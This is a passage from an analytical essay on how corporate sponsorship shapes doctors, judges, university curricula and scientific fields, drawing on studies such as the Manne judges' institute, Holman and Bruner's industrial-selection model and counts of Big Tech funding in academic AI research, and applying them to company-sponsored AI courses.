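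Two of the same researchers, Epstein and Barry, also worked on a study with nearly the opposite result. Anderson, Huskamp and colleagues (2015), in *Antipsychotic prescribing*, compared psychiatrists at 101 academic medical centres with more than 11,000 psychiatrists elsewhere between 2008 and 2011. Heavily promoted antipsychotics made up a little under two-thirds of prescriptions almost everywhere, however strict the rules. Compared with psychiatrists at centres that never complied with the recommended policies, those at the strictest centres were very slightly less likely to prescribe these drugs. But they increased their use of new and reformulated antipsychotics by more, the reverse of what the policies were supposed to do.

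These studies' results may differ because restrictions work on trainees, who are still forming habits, but do little for doctors who already have them. Anderson and colleagues studied psychiatrists working at the centres, while King and Epstein followed people who had trained under the rules. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also covered different drugs.

### Economics courses for federal judges

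Federal judges in the United States serve for life and often decide disputes between companies and the agencies that regulate them. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught them economics in intensive two-week courses. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Henry Manne, the founder, recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust law, which limits monopolies, and all eleven paid. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

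The teaching was serious, and judges appointed by presidents of both parties praised it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a leading liberal on the Supreme Court, thanked the institute for explaining regression analysis. The lecturers included conservative economists such as Milton Friedman and liberal ones such as Paul Samuelson, but their subjects were not equally important. Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, according to a former director. George Priest, who taught there regularly, said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous".

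*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. It left out judges who never attended, because their decisions had followed a different trend from the start. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so attending should not have changed which cases a judge got. For about its first decade, the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

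| Outcome | Change after attending | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal judges' opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been moving this way |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 points in the first six years | Small sample, and one estimate is only 5 points |
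| Prison sentences by trial judges | Up 6 points | The judges' earlier trends may not have been parallel |
| Votes in antitrust cases | Mostly no clear change | Only about 100 cases |

The result for the agencies is the most relevant to sponsors, but there are two reasons to be cautious about it. In several versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended. This trend disappears in other versions, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out that some judges attended because their views were changing. The result also depends on giving each judge equal weight in each year. It does not hold when each case has equal weight, which makes busy courts count for more.

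No other scholars seem to have published a detailed rebuttal, but the paper's claims have shrunk over successive drafts. In 2017 Ash and colleagues reported that the course predicted certain decisions better than a judge's political party did, and that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had attended. In 2018 The Intercept quoted their finding of a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against the agencies. The abstract of their 2022 working paper still included laxer antitrust decisions. Of these findings, the abstract of their 2026 article mentions only the votes against agencies, and the accepted text reports little sign that the course affected colleagues who had not attended.

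Even so, the sentencing pattern makes it hard to attribute everything to the hotel or the company of other judges. Prison sentences showed a clear rise of 8 percentage points for crimes other than drug offences. For drug crimes the rise was half that and could have been chance. Friedman argued in his lectures for legalising recreational drugs, so the judges may have taken in some of what he taught. The sponsors probably had little interest in sentencing, which was not a main subject of the course. The evidence of an effect is weakest on antitrust, which Manne had used to raise the money.

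Some judges described the change themselves. E. Grady Jolly, an appeal judge, wrote that the course had given him "a sound theoretical and rational structure for my decisions". In 1993 he rejected an Environmental Protection Agency order for an alternative water supply after groundwater contamination, partly to deter what he saw as the agency's unrestrained spending. He might have ruled the same way without the course. Other judges have cited the case more than 200 times.

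Ash and colleagues think that the judges would have seen through crude propaganda, and that economics persuaded them because it was a rigorous subject taught by people with reputations to protect. The training may also have made them better at their jobs, since Baye and Wright found in 2011 that judges who had taken such courses were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed. A sponsored course can therefore improve people's work and also move them in the direction its sponsors like. The organisers could influence the judges without teaching anything false, because they chose the subjects and gave the important ones to the more conservative lecturers.

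Those two weeks may account for only part of the effect. The organisers kept sending the judges material and inviting them to other events, and Republican-appointed judges who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network.

### Ayn Rand as set reading

BB&T, a large bank in the south-eastern United States, paid for courses to spread the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand among students. Her philosophy, Objectivism, praises free markets and rational self-interest. The bank's chief executive, John Allison, admired Rand and believed that the left controlled the universities and that someone had to win them back. Beets (2015), in *BB&T, Atlas Shrugged, and the Ethics of Corporation Influence on College Curricula*, identified 63 colleges and universities that had made agreements with the bank. The amounts ranged from $150,000 for Shenandoah University to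 $4.9 million for Clemson, and averaged $1.1 million. The bank usually paid in yearly instalments, often over a decade, and could stop paying if it was unhappy with the results.

Most agreements required a new course on the moral foundations of capitalism that included Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. In some courses it was the only book on the syllabus, according to the news site Inside Higher Ed. Florida State University also had to consult the Ayn Rand Institute on speakers for a lecture series and give the novel to every business undergraduate, McClatchy reported. The bank's spokesperson defended the gifts, saying "all we want is to make Rand part of the dialogue". But the contract at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte went well beyond that, requiring professors who taught the course to "have a positive interest in" Objectivism.

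*Universities, the Major Battleground in the Fight for Reason and Capitalism*, an article by Gary Jones in the magazine of the American Association of University Professors, reports that the faculty at Charlotte learned of these terms three years after the university had accepted them. Jones taught at Western Carolina University, where the original agreement obliged lecturers to work closely with the Ayn Rand Institute. The faculty there objected in 2008, and within months the university had negotiated new terms, under which lecturers would consider, at their own discretion, assigning parts of the novel alongside other writings for and against capitalism. The university also adopted a policy that requires faculty to review any gift that could affect the curriculum.

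Other universities reacted differently. Faculty at Meredith College rejected the bank's money in 2006, according to a report that Beets cites. The dean of the University of Kentucky's business school, a self-described fan of Rand, negotiated a new agreement because he thought the old one favoured her too much (Lexington Herald-Leader). At Clemson and two other universities, staff told Jones they were satisfied with how much the faculty had been involved in reviewing the courses. Guilford College's governing bodies did not learn of its ten-year, $500,000 grant until after the college had signed, as the AAUP also reported.

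The gifts changed what universities taught, since business schools had rarely taught Objectivism without outside money. But none of these accounts measured whether students came to favor capitalism more, and they may not have. Beets cites research suggesting that the liberal views of many professors have no large effect on their students. If that is right, a single novel might not have much effect either, although students who read nothing else on a subject have less to weigh it against.

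### How far this applies to AI courses

The prescribing studies are most relevant to free software and credits, because AI companies, like drug companies, sell competing products that newly qualified people may soon have to choose between. A student who learned to program with Claude at Howard or ANU might recommend it to her first employer without comparing it with anything else. If the effect is similar to that in King's and Epstein's studies, it would change a few choices in every hundred. That could be worth a lot to a company, but would do limited harm if the rival products were about equally good.

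A safety course has more in common with the Manne institute. AI companies have a large interest in regulation, and some students will go on to test models, advise legislators or work for a regulator. The choice of subjects matters in both cases. Manne's liberal economists got harmless topics, and in Barak's course the only listed guest for the week on AI's economic effects was OpenAI's chief economist. I don't expect students to leave such a course with false beliefs, but they might come to see fewer questions as open.

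University AI courses differ from Manne's in ways that should protect students. They last a term, and the professors who run and grade them can assign a critic's paper alongside a company's. But this protection depends on the professors' control. At Charlotte, the professors did not know what the university had agreed to, and Barak was both the professor in charge and an OpenAI employee.

Rival companies also often share a syllabus, as they did in Barak's course, whereas the courses Bowman and Pearle studied each had one main sponsor. Sharing a syllabus should make students less likely to favour one company's product, but it offers less protection on questions where the companies agree. Manne's donors were also separate companies, and they readily agreed on antitrust.

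The hardest difference to overcome is that AI graduates make no recorded choice comparable to a doctor's prescription. Employers usually choose the model, the leading products change every few months, and no database records whether an engineer accepted a weak safety test. Researchers would have to follow graduates individually to see where they work, whose models they test and whether they publish results that a company dislikes.

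Researchers would also need a comparison group, which a course as oversubscribed as Barak's could supply. If the course chose among its qualified applicants by lottery, researchers could compare those who got in with those who did not, much as Ash and colleagues used the waiting list for Manne's course. That would measure the effect of taking the course. To find out whether the teacher's employer mattered, they would have to assign students by lottery to two parallel classes, only one of them taught by a company employee.

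## How can company funding tilt a science when no researcher is dishonest?

The doctors and judges in those studies seem to have changed their own decisions. Company money can also change what a whole field concludes even if every researcher in it works as honestly as before. Companies can do this in several ways, and they often use more than one at once. The most important for university courses is through the students whom funded researchers train.

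### What a company keeps and what it publishes

A company often learns about a product's harms before anyone else, because it makes the product and deals with the people who use it. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease, since their own workers had it. A company has little reason to hide a problem it can fix cheaply, but a strong reason to hide one if the only remedy is to sell less.

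Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), compared the projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and judged 63 to 83 per cent of the projections accurate. Exxon's scientists published some of their climate work in journals, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues go a little too far in counting Exxon among the companies that chose not to disclose what they knew. But a legislator was far more likely to see the company's advertisements, which stressed how uncertain the science was.

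Results can also go unpublished without anyone hiding them. John Hampton, a British cardiologist, described a case in the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical testing. In a trial that began around 1980, his team gave 48 heart attack patients lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, and 47 others a placebo. Nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. The team had set out to measure heartbeats, which the drug improved, and it was good practice to treat an unplanned finding about deaths with caution. The Lancet and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper. The maker dropped the drug for commercial reasons, everyone lost interest, and the trial stayed unpublished until 1993. Hampton thinks earlier publication would have strengthened the reviews that were beginning to suggest such drugs were dangerous.

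A company can exploit such a patchy record by passing on only the findings it likes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models this with scientists who test a new treatment against an old one that works half the time. A policymaker hears from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who forwards every result in which the new treatment looks worse. Suppose the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time, and twenty laboratories each try it on ten patients. By chance, about three laboratories will see fewer than five successes, and the propagandist will send the policymaker only those results.

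All three results are genuine, so a check for fraud would find nothing. This strategy is cheaper than paying for biased research, and in the model it could mislead people more effectively, particularly when many scientists were running small studies on a difficult question. Policymakers who heard from more scientists were harder to mislead.

### Choosing the test and the question

Reasonable choices about what a study compares and how strong the evidence must be can favour the sponsor. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Researchers could run such a trial perfectly and never learn that a competitor's drug was better.

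The choice of statistical standard can also tilt results. In one collaboration, Meta and outside academics studied people who stopped using its platforms before the 2020 US election, and estimated a 2.6 per cent drop in votes for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce so large a difference less than twice in a hundred tries (p = 0.015). But the researchers had tested many outcomes, so they applied a correction that raised the figure to 0.076, and the effect no longer counted as significant. This correction is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's own researchers had accepted any figure below 0.1 when they studied the platform's benefits for well-being. By that standard, the company would have had to report that Facebook affected how people voted.

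A company can fund research on a different question instead of influencing the answer to an awkward one. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on how a lack of exercise contributes to obesity. Exercise does matter to health, and the researchers who study it need not hold any particular view about soft drinks. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40 per cent concerned physical inactivity and 10 per cent highly processed food. Inactivity may be a popular topic everywhere, so these percentages would mean more alongside those for publicly funded projects. Still, someone who read only the sponsored research would think much more about exercise than about food.

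The tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was right, and it probably helped protect people from asbestos. It was also useful to cigarette makers, who wanted the public to know that lung cancer had other causes.

### Data on the company's terms

Outside researchers who depend on a company for data can study only what it lets them see. Academics in the Social Science One programme waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had already written several papers when it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were identifiable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but outsiders had no other source to check the data against.

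A later project, under way in 2025, shows how restricting data can limit what researchers are able to find. Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users through the nonprofit Center for Open Science, but the laboratories could not ask which posts the teenagers had seen or shared. Meta's internal research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body image issues, compared with 3.3 per cent for others. If this kind of content is harmful, the laboratories can do careful work and still miss the cause of the harm. There are good privacy reasons for withholding teenagers' posts, but Meta could study them and the academics could not.

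### The heart-rhythm drugs

Industrial selection takes less effort from the company than any of these methods. Researchers in most fields disagree about how to do their research, and some approaches will produce results that suit the company better than others. The company funds the researchers who already use the more favorable approaches and doesn't have to tell them what to do.

The standard example comes from the drugs that Hampton was studying. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which a chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled with blood. These patients were more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s several drugs could suppress the extra beats. It seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives. But Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment.

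*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts a case researched by the philosopher Bennett Holman. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies organised a conference to decide what the companies had to prove about drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. They could count deaths or extra heartbeats, and counting heartbeats was much cheaper. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist supported by several companies, led the expert panel, and most speakers favoured counting heartbeats. The FDA agreed, although several of its own staff acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients. The companies then increased funding for researchers who shared Morganroth's view, and hired some to teach seminars for cardiologists who might prescribe the drugs.

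A trial funded by the US government finally counted deaths. Patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed received either one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on the placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early. The final figures, in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

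By then, doctors had prescribed the drugs widely. *Reporting bias in medical research* quotes Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which put the number of deaths above American combat losses in wars such as Korea and Vietnam. Any such total extrapolates from trials to everyone who took the drugs, so it is very uncertain, but the drugs clearly killed a lot of people.

Selection was not the only cause. By Holman's account, Morganroth prevented critical discussion at the conference, and the companies published some favourable studies several times over and sometimes hindered contrary ones. But Hampton's team had believed for ordinary scientific reasons that suppressing extra heartbeats would help patients, and the companies gave more money and prominence to people who already held that belief.

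### Holman and Bruner's model

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Holman and Justin Bruner tested whether selection alone could do this much damage. They built a computer model of twenty scientists who choose between two treatments, one of which is better. Each scientist tries the treatment she thinks is better, then revises her opinion based on her own results and her colleagues'. Without industry influence, the community usually settles on the better treatment.

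They then made the scientists less alike. Some produce more results than others, and new people enter the field as others leave. Methods also differ, so the same treatment looks more successful in one laboratory than in another. In the model, each scientist's success rate is drawn from a bell curve centred on the treatment's true rate, and a wider curve means more varied methods. The company sets a threshold and funds every scientist whose method gives its product a success rate above it. The money lets these scientists produce more, but does not change their methods or their results.

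Even with modest funding, the company quickly moved the community away from the better treatment. This was easier when methods varied more, because the company had more extreme ones to choose from. The result was uncomfortable because many philosophers of science had seen a variety of methods as protection against bias.

Public money did not necessarily help either. When a public funder rewarded productive scientists, it made things worse, because the company's scientists were already publishing more. Things improved when the funder ignored company-sponsored work in judging productivity. In practice, a funder could do that only if scientists reliably disclosed who had funded their work.

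In the model, the company unrealistically knows from the start how favourable each scientist's method is. In later simulations with a hundred scientists, the company had to fund people, see what they found, and decide whether to fund them again. It could still lead the community to the wrong answer if methods varied enough, though it had to keep trying scientists at random to find the useful ones. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random slowed the shift.

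Simulations like these show that selection can mislead a field of honest researchers, but not how often it has. They also leave out much of what real scientists do, such as arguing about whose method is better.

### A toy example

Suppose a hundred laboratories study whether a product is harmful, and each runs one study per generation. Half use method A, which finds harm 80 per cent of the time, and half use method B, which finds harm 20 per cent of the time. Every laboratory trains one successor, who takes over its work and its method. The company pays for a second trainee in each laboratory that uses method B, and these trainees start their own laboratories.

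| Generation | Laboratories using A | Laboratories using B | Studies that find harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| First | 50 | 100 | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| Second | 50 | 200 | 80 of 250 | 32% |
| Third | 50 | 400 | 120 of 450 | 27% |

After *g* generations, the share of studies that find harm is (0.8 + 0.2 × 2^*g*) ÷ (1 + 2^*g*), which falls towards 20 per cent. Nobody in the example changes method, hides a result or loses a job. The number of studies that find harm even rises, from 50 to 120. But a minister who goes by the share of studies that find harm will be more reassured with each generation.

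If a public funder divided its grants according to the number of studies each group produced, 89 per cent of its money would go to users of method B by the third generation. If it instead paid for a second trainee in every laboratory that used method A, that share would stay at 50 per cent.

Which method is better in this example depends on whether the product is dangerous. If it is, method A gives the correct answer much more often, and the company's money has made the field worse. If the product is safe, method B is better and the money has helped. The company would fund the same laboratories either way, because it chooses them for the answers they get.

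### Why trainees make teaching part of the mechanism

If the company paid only for equipment, the laboratories using method B would publish more for a few years and then return to normal when the grants ended. The effect of funding trainees lasts much longer, because they may use what they learned for a whole career and teach it to their own students. How to Beat Science and Influence People lists this influence through trainees among the effects of industrial selection, alongside more publications and larger studies.

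*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses a similar idea to explain why scientists avoid risky projects. In its model, old laboratories close, and a student from the most successful of a random group of laboratories starts a new one, since students from successful laboratories are more likely to get jobs. The students resemble their advisers but do not copy them exactly.

The effect of company funding depends heavily on how closely students follow their advisers. Suppose that in the toy example the company spends its money in the same way, but one new laboratory head in ten abandons the adviser's method for the other one. The share of studies that find harm falls from 50 per cent to 42, then 37, then 34, and eventually levels off at about 31 per cent instead of 20.

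Courses are one place where students might gain that independence. A doctoral student whose laboratory uses method B could learn method A in a class, and learn why its users distrust method B. If the class teaches only method B, the student loses that chance. Donated API credits may have a mild effect of this kind in AI courses, since they make it cheaper to teach students to prompt a closed model than to examine the internals of an open one.

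Teachers also pass on only a selection of the evidence, because no course has time for all of it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* argues that lecturers have to rely on their own beliefs to choose what to include, so an honest, independent lecturer can spread a company's bias without knowing it. In the toy example, a lecturer who assigned ten typical studies from the third generation would include about three that found harm.

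Giving both sides equal time does not fully solve the problem. The same paper models a journalist who always reports one result for each side. Policymakers who relied on these reports learned the truth more slowly than those who saw every result, and the balanced reports never worked better than results picked at random. A lecturer who pairs each company paper with a critical one could mislead students in the same way if the evidence is lopsided. But unlike the policymakers in the model, who can only add up results, students can learn to examine how a study reached its result. This is a good reason to prefer debates like Princeton's, in which students had to say which experiments a paper lacked, to a reading list with one paper from each side.

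### How large the bias is

The best measurements come from medicine, where most published trials include their funding source. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. It included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

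Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, with a plausible range of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although Lundh and colleagues rated that evidence as low quality. Their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when people write up their findings. Only four papers compared results on side effects, too few to draw a conclusion.

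The differences can be much larger when a finding threatens the whole product. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturers had funded the work. Among experiments that tested a drink's effects, none of the 16 funded only by industry found an unfavourable effect, compared with seven of the 19 others.

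Tobacco is a more extreme case. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the evidence on breathing other people's smoke. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not harmful, and people with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. After accounting for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, Barnes and Bero found that only a tie to the industry predicted whether a review would conclude "not harmful". The reviewers had much the same research to draw on, so their disagreement mostly reflects how they selected and interpreted the studies.

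The closest parallel to an AI company's gift to a university is a fossil fuel company's gift to a university energy centre. In *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp used software to score the tone of these centres' reports. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres that depended less on this funding were more neutral about gas and preferred solar and hydroelectric power. A favourable tone does not make a report wrong. A gas company would also naturally give to a centre that already liked gas, so the results fit this kind of industrial selection at least as well as they fit pressure on the centres' staff.

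### Might companies simply pick better researchers?

Sponsored research might differ from other research because it is better, since a company with millions to spend has good reason to choose competent scientists. Some evidence supports this. Cochrane found that sponsored trials were no worse on most standard checks of method, such as whether they assigned patients to treatments properly, and were better at keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Companies also drop many drugs before large trials begin, so those they do test may be more likely to work.

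But better research should come closer to the truth regardless of who pays. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90 per cent of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's own drug. They called their paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Researchers' skill cannot explain this circular ranking. It also cannot explain the case of the heart-rhythm drugs, where a later trial counted deaths and showed that the companies' preferred method had given the wrong answer.

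Publication records cannot reveal whether company funding has biased research, because a leading journal may publish a careful trial that measured the wrong thing. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) compares how philosophers and researchers on science policy have studied company funding. Academics who work with companies publish more than others. Several studies found that their work was no better, though one found that working with companies led to more articles and to articles in higher-ranked journals. The gains in output seem to reverse when joint projects make up more than 30 to 40 per cent of someone's work. A more worrying result is that researchers with company funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for their data, methods or materials, which makes their work harder for outsiders to check.

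The most informative evidence would come from papers written before the funding. Experts could rate the quality of these papers, by both funded and unfunded researchers, without knowing who wrote them, and separately record whether the conclusions suited the companies that later gave the grants. If quality predicted who got funded and conclusions did not, the companies were picking better researchers. If researchers of equal quality were more likely to get funding when their conclusions were convenient, that would be industrial selection. A change in a researcher's conclusions after the grant would point to influence. Most of the studies above compare funded with unfunded work only after the funding, so they cannot separate selection from influence, and a field could have both.

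The disasters in this literature also give a one-sided picture because, as *What, Me Worry?* points out, philosophers usually start with a case that already looks harmful and ask what went wrong. But companies often need the right answer. An oil company that funds research on where to drill loses money if the geology is wrong, and drug companies likewise lose money if much of their early research is wrong. The danger is greatest where a true finding could reduce the company's sales or bring in regulation. An AI company can therefore be a good sponsor of research on why its model makes programming mistakes, since its customers will notice them, but a much less reliable sponsor of research on whether the model should be sold.

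## What does company funding do to academic AI research?

Researchers could measure sponsorship bias in medicine because a drug trial has a clear result and the paper usually names its funder. Many AI papers lack a clear result or don't name their funders. Studies of company money in AI have therefore mostly counted what is on public record, such as grants listed on professors' CVs, companies thanked in papers, and citations. These counts show that company money is common and that the papers it supports get a lot of attention. They are much weaker evidence on whether the money changes researchers' conclusions.

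### Professors with company money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known count of company funding among professors, though it is now several years old. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received company money at some point. The share rose to 84 per cent when they also counted company support during a professor's own training and past work for the companies, including internships.

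These percentages leave out professors who had published too little about their funding. For company grants, 118 of the 267 professors were left out. The true share would be 29 per cent if none of the 118 had taken a grant and 73 per cent if all of them had. A small award from many years ago also counted the same as a grant that paid for half a laboratory.

Abdalla and Abdalla were particularly worried about professors who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI. Of the 33 whose funding they knew, 19 (58 per cent) had received company grants, the same share as among professors who worked on AI in general (48 of 83). At these four universities, companies seem to have funded AI researchers as a group without singling out the ethicists.

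Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at opinion pieces on AI's effects on society in the journals Nature and Science. Ten of the 17 had an author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) overstate this result in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, citing it as 59 per cent of papers on the subject in top AI journals.

### Who pays for the conferences

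AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences, which technology companies also help pay for. At least two of Abdalla and Abdalla's 14 companies sponsored NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, at the highest level every year from 2015, and later more than five did. Google gave money to FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computer systems, in all three years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked, and Microsoft and Facebook each did so in two. According to Stanford HAI, FAccT had only about 630 attendees in 2025, compared with more than 26,000 at NeurIPS. FAccT therefore probably has fewer other ways to raise money.

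Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the companies. The exception, a workshop on AI in financial services, had the heads of AI from four big banks as organisers.

Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether sponsors affected which papers the conferences accepted. Company researchers are also natural choices to organise workshops, since companies do so much of the field's work. A sponsor has more influence when it plans the programme itself, as the organisers of Manne's courses for judges did. Abdalla and Abdalla cite an account of Google sponsoring and planning a conference in order to change the debate about monopoly, and inviting a "token Google critic".

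### Papers that thank a company

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of professors, but newer studies cover far more papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on language processing and classifies their authors by the employers printed under their names. About 28 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and was more than a third in 2024. Only about a tenth of these papers came from company authors alone, so most were joint work. Bosten and Kleinberg counted any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but their method misses a professor who has a Google grant and gives only a university address.

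Gnewuch and Ruas looked for the grants themselves, using Scopus, a publication database that records the funders researchers thank in their acknowledgements. One person went through the funders that had supported more than ten papers and marked those that were neither public nor non-profit as companies. Software then searched the rarer funders for names that closely matched those companies. The paper's title refers to Big Tech, but the count includes other companies too.

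Companies funded 0.6 per cent of papers at ten leading AI conferences in 1998, 4 per cent in 2016 and 11 per cent in 2020. By 2022 the share had fallen to 9 per cent. The main comparison covers 49,811 papers from 2018 to 2022.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Papers with "high impact" | Average age of works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 12% | 4.8 years |
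| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4% | 4.9 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 2% | about 5 years |

The typical company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the typical paper with public or non-profit funding. The "high impact" column makes the gap look larger than it is. The company-funded papers have an h5-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers, which favors smaller groups. The publicly funded group is about five times the size of the company-funded one, but if both had the same spread of citations, its index would be less than five times as high.

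Who funded a paper also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and say this means funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation. The share explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2 per cent.

Company-funded papers might get more citations for innocent reasons. Companies may choose researchers who are already well known, and they help produce tools that thousands of others use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch, software for building AI models. The "none" group is also hard to interpret. A paper by Google employees may list no funder because their salaries paid for the work, so this method would probably count it as unfunded.

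Gnewuch and Ruas also conclude that company-funded research is insular, meaning that it mostly cites itself. The share of its citations that went to company-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups, and about 3 points above the other two groups. But the other groups favoured their own papers even more strongly, so this is poor evidence that company money makes researchers unusually inward-looking.

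The finding that company-funded papers cite newer work than papers without funding is weaker still, because the difference averages only about three months. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study does not cover the period of heavy investment that followed.

### Where the graduates and the papers went

Companies have also changed AI research by hiring its researchers. In a 2023 article on industry's growing influence, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites this figure as evidence of a brain drain. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives the same percentage for 2023 and calls it a huge increase on two decades earlier.

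The latest figures are better for universities. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went to academia, according to Stanford HAI. The share going to industry fell from 77 to 62.75 per cent, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post about Stanford HAI's report. There were 122 new PhDs in 2024 for every 100 in 2022, and 62.75 per cent of 122 is about 77, so the number going to industry stayed flat. The report says that the share "stayed flat", which cannot be right if all of the growth went to academia.

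In computing as a whole, the share of new PhDs who go into industry has changed little. The Computing Research Association surveys North American departments every year, and among those that reported throughout, companies hired 60.4 per cent of new PhDs with known jobs in 2020 and 61.4 per cent in 2025. Although most new PhDs still go to companies, universities are not running out of people who could teach AI.

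Companies make nearly all the notable AI models, but in 2024 academics produced 68 per cent of AI publications whose authors had a known affiliation, while industry produced 11.5 per cent. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024 (Stanford HAI).

Companies still matter to the most-cited research despite the fall. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024. The index credits only six to industry because it counts papers written jointly with universities separately. Companies may also be publishing less of what they know. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that some now prefer to release technical reports on their own websites, without peer review. If so, academics could write a growing share of the papers while outsiders learn less about the most important models.

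### Ties that papers leave out

The counts of funding all depend on researchers reporting it, and many seem not to. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received Meta grants or fellowships. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Facebook or Meta as a funder.

The thousand are people and the 472 are papers, so we can't conclude that 47 per cent of funded researchers disclosed their funding. One person might thank Meta in five papers, and another might write none. If everyone who acknowledged Meta had done so in five single-author papers, the 472 would represent fewer than a hundred people. Researchers can also properly leave Meta out of a paper that it did not fund and that has nothing to do with its business. The thousand also excludes people who received informal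 grants directly. The numbers are a good reason to suspect underreporting, but they aren't enough to estimate how much there is.

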